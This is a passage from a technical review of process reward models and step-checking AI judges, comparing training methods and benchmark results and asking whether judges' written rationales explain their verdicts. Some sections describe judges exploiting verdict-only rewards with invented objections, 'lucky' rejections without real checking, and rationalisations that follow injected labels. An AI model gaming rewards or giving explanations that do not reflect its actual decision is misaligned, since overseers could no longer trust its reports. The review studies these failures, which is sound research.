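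Reinforcement learning without a rationale added 10.2 points for the smaller judge and 12.2 for the larger one. Adding a rationale gave another 1.9 and 12.6 points, respectively. The training method accounts for most of the improvement in the smaller judge and about half in the larger one. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's greater reasoning ability. This is plausible, because working through a calculation in writing helps only if the model usually gets it right.

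They also say that removing the rationale made the judge generally worse at recognising both right and wrong steps. In the 7-billion-parameter results, however, the rationale mainly helped the judge find mistakes. Without it, the judge found 19 percentage points fewer of the first errors but passed only 1 point fewer of the flawless solutions. On grade-school problems, it passed slightly more flawless solutions without the rationale (82.5% against 80.0%).

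Balancing the numbers of right and wrong training examples also mattered a great deal. Without it, the large judge's score fell to 47.9, the same as without a rationale, but for a different reason: it passed 10 points more of the flawless solutions and missed many more errors. The imbalance wasn't extreme, with 56.5% of the smaller model's ratio labels positive at the 0.8 threshold.

The model trained by reinforcement learning without a rationale differs from the scorer in more than the training algorithm. Xiong and colleagues describe balancing only for the reinforcement learning runs, and their scorers judge all the chunks of a solution in one conversation instead of one chunk per prompt. Balancing alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because the model got better at both finding errors and accepting solutions without errors.

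A more serious gap is that Xiong and colleagues don't report how well the judge trained by imitation performed at 7 billion parameters, only that its loss levelled off there too. The rationale helped most at this size, so the ablation can't show whether reinforcement learning was necessary for that benefit. Rahman and colleagues found that imitating rationales worked slightly worse than training on the labels alone, which is some evidence that it was necessary.

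### Imitation with a stronger teacher

GenPRM shows that imitation does not always stall. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.2 from a single judgement without reinforcement learning, well above StepWiser's best result. Its strong teacher and its starting model, which already wrote long reasoning, may matter more than whether the training is online.

In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of both stages on one 4-billion-parameter judge. They first trained it to imitate step analyses by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. Each analysis considers whether the step fits the earlier ones, whether later steps use it reasonably, whether it helps solve the problem and whether it is correct in itself. After this stage, the judge scored 72.3 on ProcessBench and 72.9 on PRMBench. They then trained it with GRPO on cases where it had given at least one wrong verdict, and the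 scores rose to 74.3 and 73.9.

GRPO without the imitation stage failed to converge. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the four-part analysis and its format at the same time. StepWiser has a simpler format and didn't need an imitation stage. The GPRM judge also reads the steps that come after the one it is judging. Without them, the imitation-trained version scored only 56.3, so the judge's overall score isn't comparable with StepWiser's. Both of its training stages used the same kind of input, though, so the 2-point gain from reinforcement learning suggests that reinforcement learning adds much less once a strong teacher has supplied good examples.

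### The best result and its baselines

StepWiser's best score from a single judgement was 61.9, with value-plus-advantage labels, compared with 39.7 for the scorer with the same type of labels. Taking a majority vote over eight judgements raised the judge's score to 64.1. Xiong and colleagues attribute this modest gain to the judge having only two possible verdicts, so that voting can correct less than it does in ordinary problem-solving. But GenPRM also has two verdicts, and using eight judgements raised its score by 5 points. Another possible reason is that reinforcement learning made StepWiser's judgements more alike, so that they shared the same mistakes.

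The comparison with other researchers' models is weaker. The best of the scorers that Xiong and colleagues list reached 42.1. They leave out Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which appeared seven months earlier and scores 73.5. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists another 7-billion-parameter scorer, UniversalPRM, at 74.3. Both were trained on labels produced with help from stronger models. Xiong and colleagues cite the Qwen team's work and argue that better labelling is a separate improvement that could be combined with their method.

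This design is reasonable for a controlled experiment, but it limits the conclusion. The result shows that a judge trained by reinforcement learning finds errors much better than a fine-tuned scorer when both use rollout labels and start from the same model, but not that judges are better than scorers in general. The controlled baseline was also weak. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a scorer added only a few points to the 32.6 it scores on ProcessBench with just a prompt. However, Xiong and colleagues chose their label thresholds mainly by which produced the best scorers, which favoured the baseline.

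They also argued that training on fixed datasets limits how well a PRM generalises to new reasoning. StepWiser only partly avoids this limitation. It generates new judgements at every update, but the solutions and labels come from a fixed dataset that the researchers built before training.

ProcessBench tests some generalisation, since its solutions come from twelve other models. StepWiser is more accurate than the scorer there, but it is also more accurate on held-out solutions from its own training source. Generalising better would mean losing less accuracy when the material changes. With ratio labels, the 7-billion-parameter scorer falls from 48.6 on grade-school problems to 25.4 on Omni-MATH, a drop of 23.2 points, while StepWiser falls from 72.6 to 49.8, a drop of 22.8. StepWiser loses less in proportion to its starting score (31% against 48%), but the absolute drop is almost the same.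 The evidence supports higher accuracy on mathematics written by other models, but Xiong and colleagues didn't test other subjects or the long, self-correcting solutions of thinking models.

### A question about errors and a reward for success

StepWiser prompts its judge to decide whether a chunk contains an explicit error, but the judge's reward depends on how the chunk changed the policy's success rate. These criteria can conflict. Suppose the policy reaches the right answer in 12 of 16 attempts after step 2 of the fraction problem, but in only 8 of 16 after step 3, because it tends to make mistakes when expanding brackets. Step 3, 5x = 2(3x − 7), is correct, but its value ratio is 0.67, below the 0.7 threshold for the 7-billion-parameter judge, so it gets a negative label.

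If three judgements correctly find no mistake and the fourth invents one, only the fourth earns the reward. GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73, which makes the invented objection more likely. When there is a real mistake that the policy usually repairs, the reward can instead go to judgements that overlook it.

Consistent with this problem, the 7-billion-parameter judge trained with ratio labels passed 80.0% of the flawless solutions to grade-school problems but only 50.2% of those to Omni-MATH problems. The Qwen team's PRM, trained on human labels, passed 86.3% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions. Being weaker at difficult mathematics could also make a judge reject sound work, so the labels may not be the only cause. A fair test would train the same judge on human labels by reinforcement learning.

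### Search and data selection

A label based on success suits guided search better, because the aim is to reach the right answer. Xiong and colleagues used StepWiser to check each chunk as the policy wrote it. If the judge rejected a chunk, the system deleted it and the policy tried again from the same point, up to five times. In the fraction problem, the system would delete the line 5x = 6x − 7 and the policy would write a new one after step 3.

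The next table gives the average accuracy on 500 MATH problems and 1,000 held-out problems from the source of the training data. For each policy, it shows the best scorer and the best judge across the three labelling rules. The token counts cover the text the policy wrote for each MATH problem, including deleted chunks.

| Policy and checker | Accuracy (%) | Tokens written by the policy |
|---|---|---|
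| 1.5B, no checker | 31.2 | 616 |
| 1.5B, scorer | 35.2 | 1,072 |
| 1.5B, StepWiser | 36.9 | 1,481 |
| 7B, no checker | 57.4 | 610 |
| 7B, scorer | 61.5 | 841 |
| 7B, StepWiser | 63.3 | 948 |

StepWiser beat the best scorer by less than 2 points at both sizes, a much smaller margin than on ProcessBench. It also led the policy to write 38% more text at the smaller size and 13% more at the larger, not counting the judge's own rationales. Xiong and colleagues interpret the extra deleted text as direct evidence that StepWiser detects errors better, but a judge that rejected chunks at random would also cause more deletions. The accuracy gain is better evidence, though a comparison at equal total computation would be needed to show that the judge was worth the extra computation.

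They also used the PRMs to select training data. They picked the solution with the highest average chunk score from those that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter policy on the selected solutions. The policy's average accuracy rose from 60.1% to 63.0% with the best judge, compared with 61.9% with the best scorer and 60.9% when they selected by the final answer alone. The judge's advantage over the scorer is small, at six of the 500 MATH problems and ten of the 1,000 held-out ones, but the judge did better on both test sets under all three labelling rules.

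### Rewarding only the verdict on the whole solution

Rollout labels account for most of the computation in StepWiser. *RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge without step labels. The judge reads a whole solution, writes an assessment and verdict for each step, and then gives a final verdict on the solution. It earns a reward of 1 if the final verdict matches whether the answer is right, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. Checking the steps carefully should help the judge get the final verdict right, so rewarding that verdict should improve the step verdicts too.

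Training alternates between the policy and the judge, with three policy updates for each judge update. The policy's early solutions were mostly wrong, and the judge soon learned to output "incorrect" every time. To prevent this, Zha and colleagues weighted each class by the inverse square root of its frequency. If 80% of solutions are wrong, each right one counts twice as much as each wrong one.

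RL Tango's judge scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, and StepWiser's scored 61.9. Xiong and colleagues say that this gap strongly suggests that step labels provide a much richer signal. However, the two judges also differed in their starting models and amount of training. RL Tango's judge started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and received roughly 110 to 140 updates of 256 solutions each. StepWiser's started from an instruction-tuned version and received 800 updates of 1,024 chunks each.

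RL Tango also includes an experiment relevant to StepWiser's use of a fixed dataset. Zha and colleagues used a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words, in which a program can check every step. The judge improved at first and then levelled off when the policy was fixed, but it kept improving when the policy was trained too, presumably because it saw new kinds of solutions.

Fan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that step labels aren't needed. Their method, TIPS, also rewards only the verdict on the whole solution, but they started from newer models and used just 3,200 solutions. The ProcessBench scores below are for 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

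| Starting model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 | 85.2 |

The second judge outscored every trained PRM in the comparison, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B at 78.3, but o1-mini scored higher, at 87.9. Part of the difference from StepWiser comes from the starting models, which both scored about 60 or more before any training as judges. Training improved best-of-8 selection much less, raising the thinking model's average from 72.8% to 73.3%.

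Fan and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why the step verdicts improve. Let Z be the rationale, Y the true step labels, D whether the solution is correct, and R what the model has worked out before it starts writing. If the final verdict is wrong with probability e, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information the rationale contains about the step labels, beyond what is in R. On the right, H(D | R) is the initial uncertainty about the solution, H_b(e) is the uncertainty of an event with probability e, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the solution that would remain if the step labels were known. Suppose the model initially has no idea whether the solution is correct (1 bit), its final verdict is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing the step labels would leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty. The rationale must then contain at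 least 0.33 bits of information about the step labels.

This doesn't guarantee that the judge can locate an error. A rationale consisting only of "the solution is wrong" could satisfy the inequality, because knowing that a solution is wrong gives some information about its steps. Evidence that the judge learns to locate errors must come from experiments.

In one such experiment, Fan and colleagues had the instruction-tuned model give its verdicts without writing a rationale. It started at 47.5 and gained only 0.7 points, while the version with a rationale gained 13.9. Without a rationale, the model's outputs hardly varied from one sample to the next, so GRPO had almost nothing to compare. The result shows that this training method needs the variety that rationales provide. But a model can sometimes learn the task without them, since StepWiser's version without rationales gained more than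 10 points over the fine-tuned scorer.

The method also fails in one case, which partly supports Xiong and colleagues. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its verdicts on whole solutions improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. The model had apparently learned to predict whether the answer was wrong without checking each step. A version that had first learned from a thinking model's reasoning improved at both tasks. StepWiser's larger judge is based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so step labels may have been useful for that model even if stronger reasoners don't need them. Outcome rewards also helped less on tool-use tasks, because a system can fail at these by leaving something out, even when no single step is clearly wrong.

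### Giving the policy the written criticism

RL Tango converts the judge's verdicts into step rewards for the policy. After 200 policy updates, the policy averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% when rewards were based only on final answers. In *STRIDE*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained their judge in the same way but gave the policy the judge's written criticism instead of a score, and the policy averaged 51.1%. The two judges' accuracy rose almost identically during training, so the improvement probably came from how the policy used the feedback.

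When the policy gets a problem wrong, STRIDE finds the first step the judge rejects and restarts the policy from that step and from each earlier one. In the fraction problem, the policy might receive steps 1 to 3 and a comment that the 2 must multiply both terms in the bracket. The new attempt earns a reward only if its final answer is right. If a misleading comment makes every attempt fail, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that comment.

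The researchers tested the restarts and the comments separately on 500 MATH problems. Restarting only at the rejected step gave 74.8% accuracy without comments and 78.5% with them. Restarting from every step up to the rejected one gave 79.1% without comments and 84.6% with them. Adding step scores to the reward lowered the 84.6% to 82.6%. The comments therefore gave the policy useful information beyond the location of the error.

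They also had GPT-5 grade the judge's comments. During training, the share that correctly located the error rose from 0.08 to 0.68 and the helpfulness rating rose from 0.12 to 0.75, although the judge's reward measured neither. A comment can help the policy even if the judge wrote it to justify a verdict it had already reached.

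## Whether the written rationale explains the verdict

A person who reads a judge's rationale to find out why it rejected a step needs the rationale to be true and to match the reasons a competent person would give. The verdict should also depend on the rationale, meaning that the verdict would have been different if the judge had written different reasons.

A rationale can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose three judges all reject step 4 (5x = 6x − 7) of the flawed fraction solution.

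| What the judge wrote, and what it would have done otherwise | True? | Matches a competent person's reason? | Verdict depends on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 2 also multiplies the 7, so the line should read 6x − 14." It would have rejected the step whatever it wrote. | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The line does not collect the x terms." It would have accepted the step without this objection. | Yes | No | Yes |
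| "The 2 also multiplies the 7, so the line should read 6x − 12." It would have accepted the step if it had expanded the bracket to 6x − 7. | No | Mostly | Yes |

All three verdicts are right, so ProcessBench would give the judges equal credit, as would a reward that depends only on the verdict. But the judges would behave differently on other steps. The second would also reject step 3, 5x = 2(3x − 7), which is correct but also leaves the x terms uncollected. The third would reject the correct line, 5x = 6x − 14, because it has 14 instead of 12. The first judge's rationale doesn't help a reader predict its next verdict.

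A reader can check from the text whether a rationale is true and whether it matches the verdict. It is harder to check whether the verdict depends on the rationale, because that concerns what the judge would have done with a different rationale. Most research so far is on truth and match.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with a person's

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured match in judges that pick the better of two responses to a request. The researchers, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators explain their preferences. GPT-5 broke each explanation into separate, concrete reasons, and the researchers kept the examples with three to seven reasons.

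Each judge had to list five reasons, most important first, and then give its verdict. Another language model scored how well each of the judge's reasons matched each human reason, from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons could count towards only one human reason, so a vague remark couldn't earn credit for several. The judge's score for an example is the highest total possible under one-to-one matching, divided by the number of human reasons. Its rationale consistency is the average of these scores over all examples.

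One request was for ads of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. The expert preferred response B for four reasons: response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, while B had the lesser fault of omitting the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also preferred B. Three of o3's reasons matched the expert's, for a score of 0.75, but none of o3-mini's did. It favoured B for its emojis and for a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, but it didn't count the characters.

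The same difference appeared across the whole test. The best of the 19 models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. The verdicts of o3-mini were about as accurate as o3's, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", a phrase that usually refers to a model that behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. Their experiments show that a judge can prefer the right response for poor reasons, but they don't test for that kind of strategy.

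The measure counts how many human reasons the judge found but doesn't penalise extra ones, so a judge could match four out of four and invent a fifth without losing marks. *RightDiff* (2026) addresses this by testing truth separately, with a grading prompt that gives no credit to a reason describing something absent from the responses, even if it matches the reference. The score of 0.4 is also hard to interpret without knowing how well two human experts would match each other. Scores from a weaker and a stronger matching model were almost identical.

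### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that multiplies two parts:

R = R_rationale × R_outcome.

R_outcome is 1 if the verdict agrees with the human preference and 0 otherwise. R_rationale is the average precision of the judge's list, which is higher when the matching reasons come early. Suppose the expert gave four reasons, and the judge's first, third and fourth reasons match three of them. At each match, the calculation takes the share of reasons so far that match, which gives 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4. Dividing the sum of these shares by the expert's four reasons gives a reward of 0.60. If the matches were in third, fourth and fifth place, the reward would be 0.36. In both cases, the reward would be 0 if the verdict were wrong.

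The next table compares this reward with one for the verdict alone. The creative-writing examples come from a separate test set with different annotators.

| Training | Consistency on HelpSteer3 (%) | Consistency on creative writing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 37.2 | 25.3 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the rationales worse. The share of rationales that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, that share fell almost to zero and consistency rose by 12 points on HelpSteer3, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing. On unfamiliar material, the combined reward did more to prevent a decline than to improve results. The judge may have learned mainly what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention.

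Judges trained with the combined reward also gave more accurate verdicts than those trained on verdicts alone. Averaged over two benchmarks, accuracy was 82.9% versus 76.8% for a 14-billion-parameter judge, and 84.6% versus 80.3% for a 30-billion-parameter judge.

The researchers also rewarded only the reasons, and the judge then gave verdicts that conflicted with the reasons it had listed. Training had improved the reasons, but nothing in it made the verdict depend on them.

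These judges compare whole responses, so not all of the findings carry over to step judges. The general warning still applies, because a step judge also chooses between two verdicts and can often be right by luck or habit. The decline under a verdict-only reward may not carry over, because length and style help to predict which response people prefer, but there are fewer such shortcuts for spotting a wrong line of algebra. In *STRIDE*, which also rewarded only the verdict, the judge's comments got much better at locating the error. Measuring consistency for step judges would also require new annotation, since the labels in PRM800K and ProcessBench show where an error is but not why it is an error.

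### Right that there is an error, wrong about where

The position of the error is still part of the reason, and researchers can check it without asking people to write explanations. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human labellers had marked every step as correct and useful. They had a language model rewrite one step from the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it, for example by changing a number or an operator.

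They tested three general-purpose models as judges: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and DeepSeek-V3.1. In the first task, the judge read the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the second, it read the whole solution and named the faulty step or reported that there was none. The researchers repeated both tasks with the original solutions to measure false alarms. All figures are percentages.

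| Judge | Altered step rejected | Original step rejected | Altered solution flagged | Altered step named | Original solution flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 88.4 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 94.2 | 68.0 | 40.4 |

On single steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors but also rejected nearly three times as many sound steps as the other two judges. On whole solutions, all three judges usually reported an error when there was one, but 28% to 37% of these reports named the wrong step. Some were only one step out, which could be a counting mistake, but about a quarter were out by two or more. The judges tended to name a step that was too early, so they weren't mainly pointing to later lines that the altered step had made inconsistent.

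The judges objected to 40–55% of solutions in which human labellers had found nothing wrong, so they may have raised the same kind of mistaken objection to altered solutions. The verdict "this solution contains an error" would then be true by coincidence, and a benchmark that scores only the verdict would count it as a success. ProcessBench is stricter about where the error is, but a judge can still name the right step and describe the fault wrongly.

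Mittal and Arike also read o4-mini's explanations for its verdicts on single steps. The explanations used phrases such as "does not follow" and "contradicts prior context" when the model caught the alteration, and "directly follows" or "a valid next step" when it missed it. This contrast is weak evidence about how the judge decided, since any judge will use approving words when it approves. The differences between the steps themselves are more informative. Mathematical symbols made up a smaller share of the text in missed steps (0.139, against 0.235 in caught steps), and missed steps contained more procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute". The judge did better when the step contained something it could recalculate. An approving rationale that contains no calculation is therefore suspect, especially if the step is mostly prose.

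Rationales are least useful when steps are missing from the reasoning. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges still rated the solutions' completeness at 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4 on average. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could see which steps were gone. The prompt's wording may partly explain this failure. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) detected 31% of omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error, at the same rate of false alarms. Mittal and Arike used one prompt per task and acknowledge that a better one might remove some of the failures.

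### A second verifier for the faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found a way for a judge to exploit a verdict-only reward and tried to close it. Their verifier reads a whole mathematical proof, lists any problems and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematical experts scored the training proofs on the same scale. The verifier's first reward was

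R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. R_format is 1 if the output contains a summary of problems and a score in the required form.

Suppose a proof deserves 0 because one line divides by a quantity that could be zero. A verifier that gives the proof 0 earns the full reward, even if it overlooks this line and objects to a valid use of induction instead. The experts' scores can't be used to detect the invented fault. The same can happen with a step judge, and the mismatch between StepWiser's prompt and its reward makes it more likely.

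The remedy is a second model, which Shao and colleagues call a meta-verifier. It reads the proof together with the verifier's analysis, and assesses whether the problems exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier on those grades by reinforcement learning. They then added its grade to the verifier's reward:

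R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

The invented objection to induction now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. An accurate analysis with a score of 0.5 instead of 0 would earn 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if the meta-verifier gave it full marks. As in Wang and colleagues' reward, the parts are multiplied, so a good result on one cannot make up for a complete failure on another.

On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average grade for the quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. The verifier had been trained to get high grades from this meta-verifier, so some of the gain could come from learning what it grades highly rather than from better analyses. Grades from experts not involved in the training would be better evidence.

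The unchanged accuracy shows that a judge's reasons can improve without making its scores more accurate, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the improvement. Wang and colleagues did see accuracy rise when they rewarded reasons, but by their own measure, their judges started with much worse reasons.

Checking a stated fault is easier than finding one, as in OSVerify, so Shao and colleagues also used the meta-verifier to label new proofs. The system generates many analyses of each proof, and several meta-verifications of each analysis that reports a problem. These meta-verifications decide by majority vote whether the analysis is valid. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem passes the vote, the proof gets 1. Otherwise, the system discards the proof or passes it to an expert. In the last two rounds of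 training, these labels replaced all human labels, and the team's spot checks found that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

A second verifier has little to check when an approval mentions no problems. It also can't establish that the verdict depends on the written rationale. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model receives only the generated text, so it can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification composed afterwards. The meta-verifier can find that a fault is real and serious enough for a score of 0, but the verifier might have given 0 even if it hadn't detected that fault.

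### Correct rejections without the work

Some rationales contain no reasons. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judges that decide whether a stronger model has solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In some conditions, the judge also read the comments of a critic, a separate model that agreed or disagreed with the solution. Hidden tests or a known answer determined which solutions were correct.

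The researchers had Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, check samples of the judges' written verdicts for independent work, such as tracing the program on an input or constructing a counterexample. The weakest judge, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, often rejected a wrong program without doing work that justified the rejection. Claude Opus flagged 30–75% of this judge's correct rejections as "lucky", depending on the condition.

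The accuracy of another judge, gpt-oss-20b, revealed little about whether it had checked the program itself. It had done so in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, when it mostly repeated what the other models had written. The quality of its verdicts hardly changed. A stronger judge, Qwen3.5-35B, did its own checking in at least 94% of correct verdicts, with or without a critic.

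The exact percentages are uncertain because one model did all the labelling, nobody compared its labels with a person's, and the programming-task samples had about 20 verdicts per type of outcome. Elasky and colleagues therefore rely on large contrasts between judges and conditions, which a consistent bias in the labelling model wouldn't explain.

Anyone can check an individual case without relying on the reviewer's labels, by comparing the rationale with the program. One program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right output was 1. The critic pointed to this input. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, then wrote in a table of test cases that the program has a special rule for 0 and prints 1. It has no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

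In the opposite error, Qwen3.5-35B rejected a correct program that both the author and the critic had endorsed. Its stated reason was that one line could overwrite the last entry of a list when an index was −1, although the line just above rules out that case. It then traced the same example twice and got two different results, both wrong. False rejections were generally like this one. The judges seldom rejected a correct solution without giving an argument, but even a long, detailed rationale could be wrong.

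These judges assessed whole solutions, but a step judge can skip the work in the same way. It might write "this expansion is incorrect" about step 4 without multiplying anything. The verdict would be right, but a reader would learn little more from the rationale than from a score alone.

### A tendency that the rationale leaves out

Zhou and colleagues' work on strictness gives the most direct evidence about what happens inside a step judge before it writes. They altered the judge's activations just before it discussed a step, where they suspected a tendency to accept or reject was already present.

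To find it, they had the judge assess each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times and kept only those the judge sometimes approved and sometimes rejected at the right step. Comparing approvals and rejections of the same solution keeps the problem and the error the same, so the average difference in activations should reflect the judge's inclination rather than the difficulty of the mathematics. They repeated the procedure with 500 correct solutions to find a direction for leniency.

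Changing the activations along these directions changed the verdicts. With Qwen3-8B on the MATH problems in ProcessBench, the best setting for strictness reduced the judge's approvals of flawed solutions by 33.3%, and the best setting for leniency reduced its rejections of correct solutions by 56.5%. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of the model's 36 layers.

This inclination never appears in the rationales. A rationale that includes "this step is correct" explains the algebra but gives no sign that a small change in the judge's internal state beforehand would have produced an objection, so it is incomplete even when every sentence in it is true.

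The rationale may still affect the verdict. Two explanations fit the result. The judge's inclination might settle the verdict directly, with the rationale as a by-product, or it might affect how carefully the judge checks the step, in which case the written check determines the verdict. The altered judges did more than switch from "correct" to "incorrect". In the bandage problem described earlier, for example, the stricter judge recalculated the expression correctly, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. To find out which is right, researchers would have to change the text and leave the activations alone.

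In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied judges that compare answers. They showed that some information can be read from a judge's activations and that changing those activations can change the verdict. Neither result proves that the judge used the information when it reached its own verdict, and they explicitly don't claim that it did. In the typical judge, editing activations a little over halfway through the network could already reverse the verdict, but the verdict became readable only about nine-tenths of the way through. The verdict can therefore take shape well before it is visible in the output.

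### How to test for dependence

A direct test edits the rationale and checks whether the verdict changes. For step 4, it could work as follows:

1. Let the judge write its rationale, stop it before the verdict, and record the probability of "Yes".
2. Replace the calculation "2 × 7 = 14, so the right-hand side should be 6x − 14" with one that agrees with the solution, and remove everything after it.
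3. Let the judge continue from the edited text and record the probability again.
4. Repeat the procedure with an edit that changes only the wording, to see how much the score moves when the reasons stay the same.

If the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.03 to 0.95 after the false calculation and stays near 0.03 after the rewording, the verdict depends on the calculation. If it stays near 0.03 in both cases, the verdict depends on something else.

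Removing the later text in step 2 matters because most rationales end with a sentence such as "so the step is wrong", and the verdict may copy it. Copying would also explain why scores after a finished rationale are usually close to 0 or 1. An experiment that changed only the closing sentence would show that the verdict depends strongly on the stated conclusion, but not whether it depends on the reasons.

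If the verdict stays the same after the edit, the result is harder to interpret. The judge might not have used its rationale, or it might have detected and corrected the false calculation. Reading the continuation helps to distinguish these cases. Deleting the whole rationale has a similar problem, since a capable judge could reach the same verdict without writing out the calculation.

No published study appears to apply this test to a step judge. The closest evidence is from comparisons such as those for GenPRM and StepWiser, where judges that wrote rationales found more errors than models that were trained on the same labels but didn't write rationales. Writing the analysis probably changed many verdicts. But the comparisons use separately trained models and report average results, so they don't show which verdicts depended on which reasons. An untrained judge in Khalifa and colleagues'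 study listed gaps in a proof and then accepted it, so a verdict doesn't always depend on the written reasons.

Researchers have run related tests on other kinds of model:

- **Judges of answers.** *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) told judges to give a verdict with no explanation. On its harder comparisons, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest were unaffected or improved slightly. For those few, the written explanation may have been unnecessary.
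- **Models that solve problems.** *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changed. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on grade-school mathematics, 54% of steps were necessary in this sense. In one example of judging the tone of a review, any single step of GPT-5.4's reasoning was enough to recover its answer.
- **Models that mark written answers.** *EDIT* (2026) took cases where the mark was wrong, rewrote one step of the model's reasoning and sampled four continuations. On history answers, at least one continuation reached the right mark in 22.0% of cases when the method chose the step, and in 16.6% when it chose a step at random from a similar position. On biology answers, the figures were 33.5% and 30.0%.

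The marking experiment comes closest to the test described above, because it edits an evaluator's own reasoning. The small gaps suggest that the choice of step made only a modest difference. Some of the corrected marks may have come just from giving the model four more attempts.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older type of program. They kept the summaries fixed but showed the true labels, swapped the labels or added an official-looking badge that carried no information. These changes should have made no difference, but the researchers found that swapped labels and empty badges led to substantial rationalisation, with the judges adapting their explanations to the label. A similar test for step judges could attribute the same line of algebra to an expert or to a student, to see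 whether judges find fault with it in their rationales only when it is attributed to the student.

Their proposed remedy is to make the verdict depend on written notes. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source. The system locks these notes, and the judge scores the summaries from them alone. Tapwal and colleagues report that this made both verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to the labels. A step judge could work the same way, with one call that writes out the check and a second that sees only the check and gives the verdict. But the first call could still be biased towards one verdict and write a check that supports it.

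## Transfer to other subjects and harder problems

A solution can be unfamiliar to a PRM in four ways. It may be about a different subject, such as contract law instead of algebra. The problem may be harder than those in the training data. A different language model may have written the solution, with its own wording and typical mistakes. Or the reasoning may take a different form, as when a policy makes an error and then backtracks to correct it. These changes tend to occur together, because harder problems get longer solutions and legal arguments are structured differently from algebra. A study that changes several at once can show that a PRM performs worse, but can't determine which change caused the drop.

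### From mathematics to law and to code

Zeng and colleagues tested mathematical PRMs on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions in 13 subjects plus an "other" category. They took about 150 questions per category and generated solutions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then took a majority vote over 16 solutions per question, weighting each solution by its lowest step score. The table shows the accuracy of a plain majority vote and how many percentage points the weighting added.

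| Subject | Majority vote (%) | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Psychology | 61.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

Both PRMs helped in mathematics, physics and chemistry but hardly at all in other subjects. One question is worth about 0.7 points, so no gain in the last five rows exceeds two questions. A PRM that gave every solution the same score would leave the vote unchanged, so we would expect gains this close to zero from scores that contain almost no information about the subject.

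One of the benchmark's law questions is whether a shopper must warn a stranger that a display case is about to fall on her. A solution might include the step that the shopper has no duty because the two have no special relationship. No calculation can check that step, so a PRM must have learned the legal rule to judge it.

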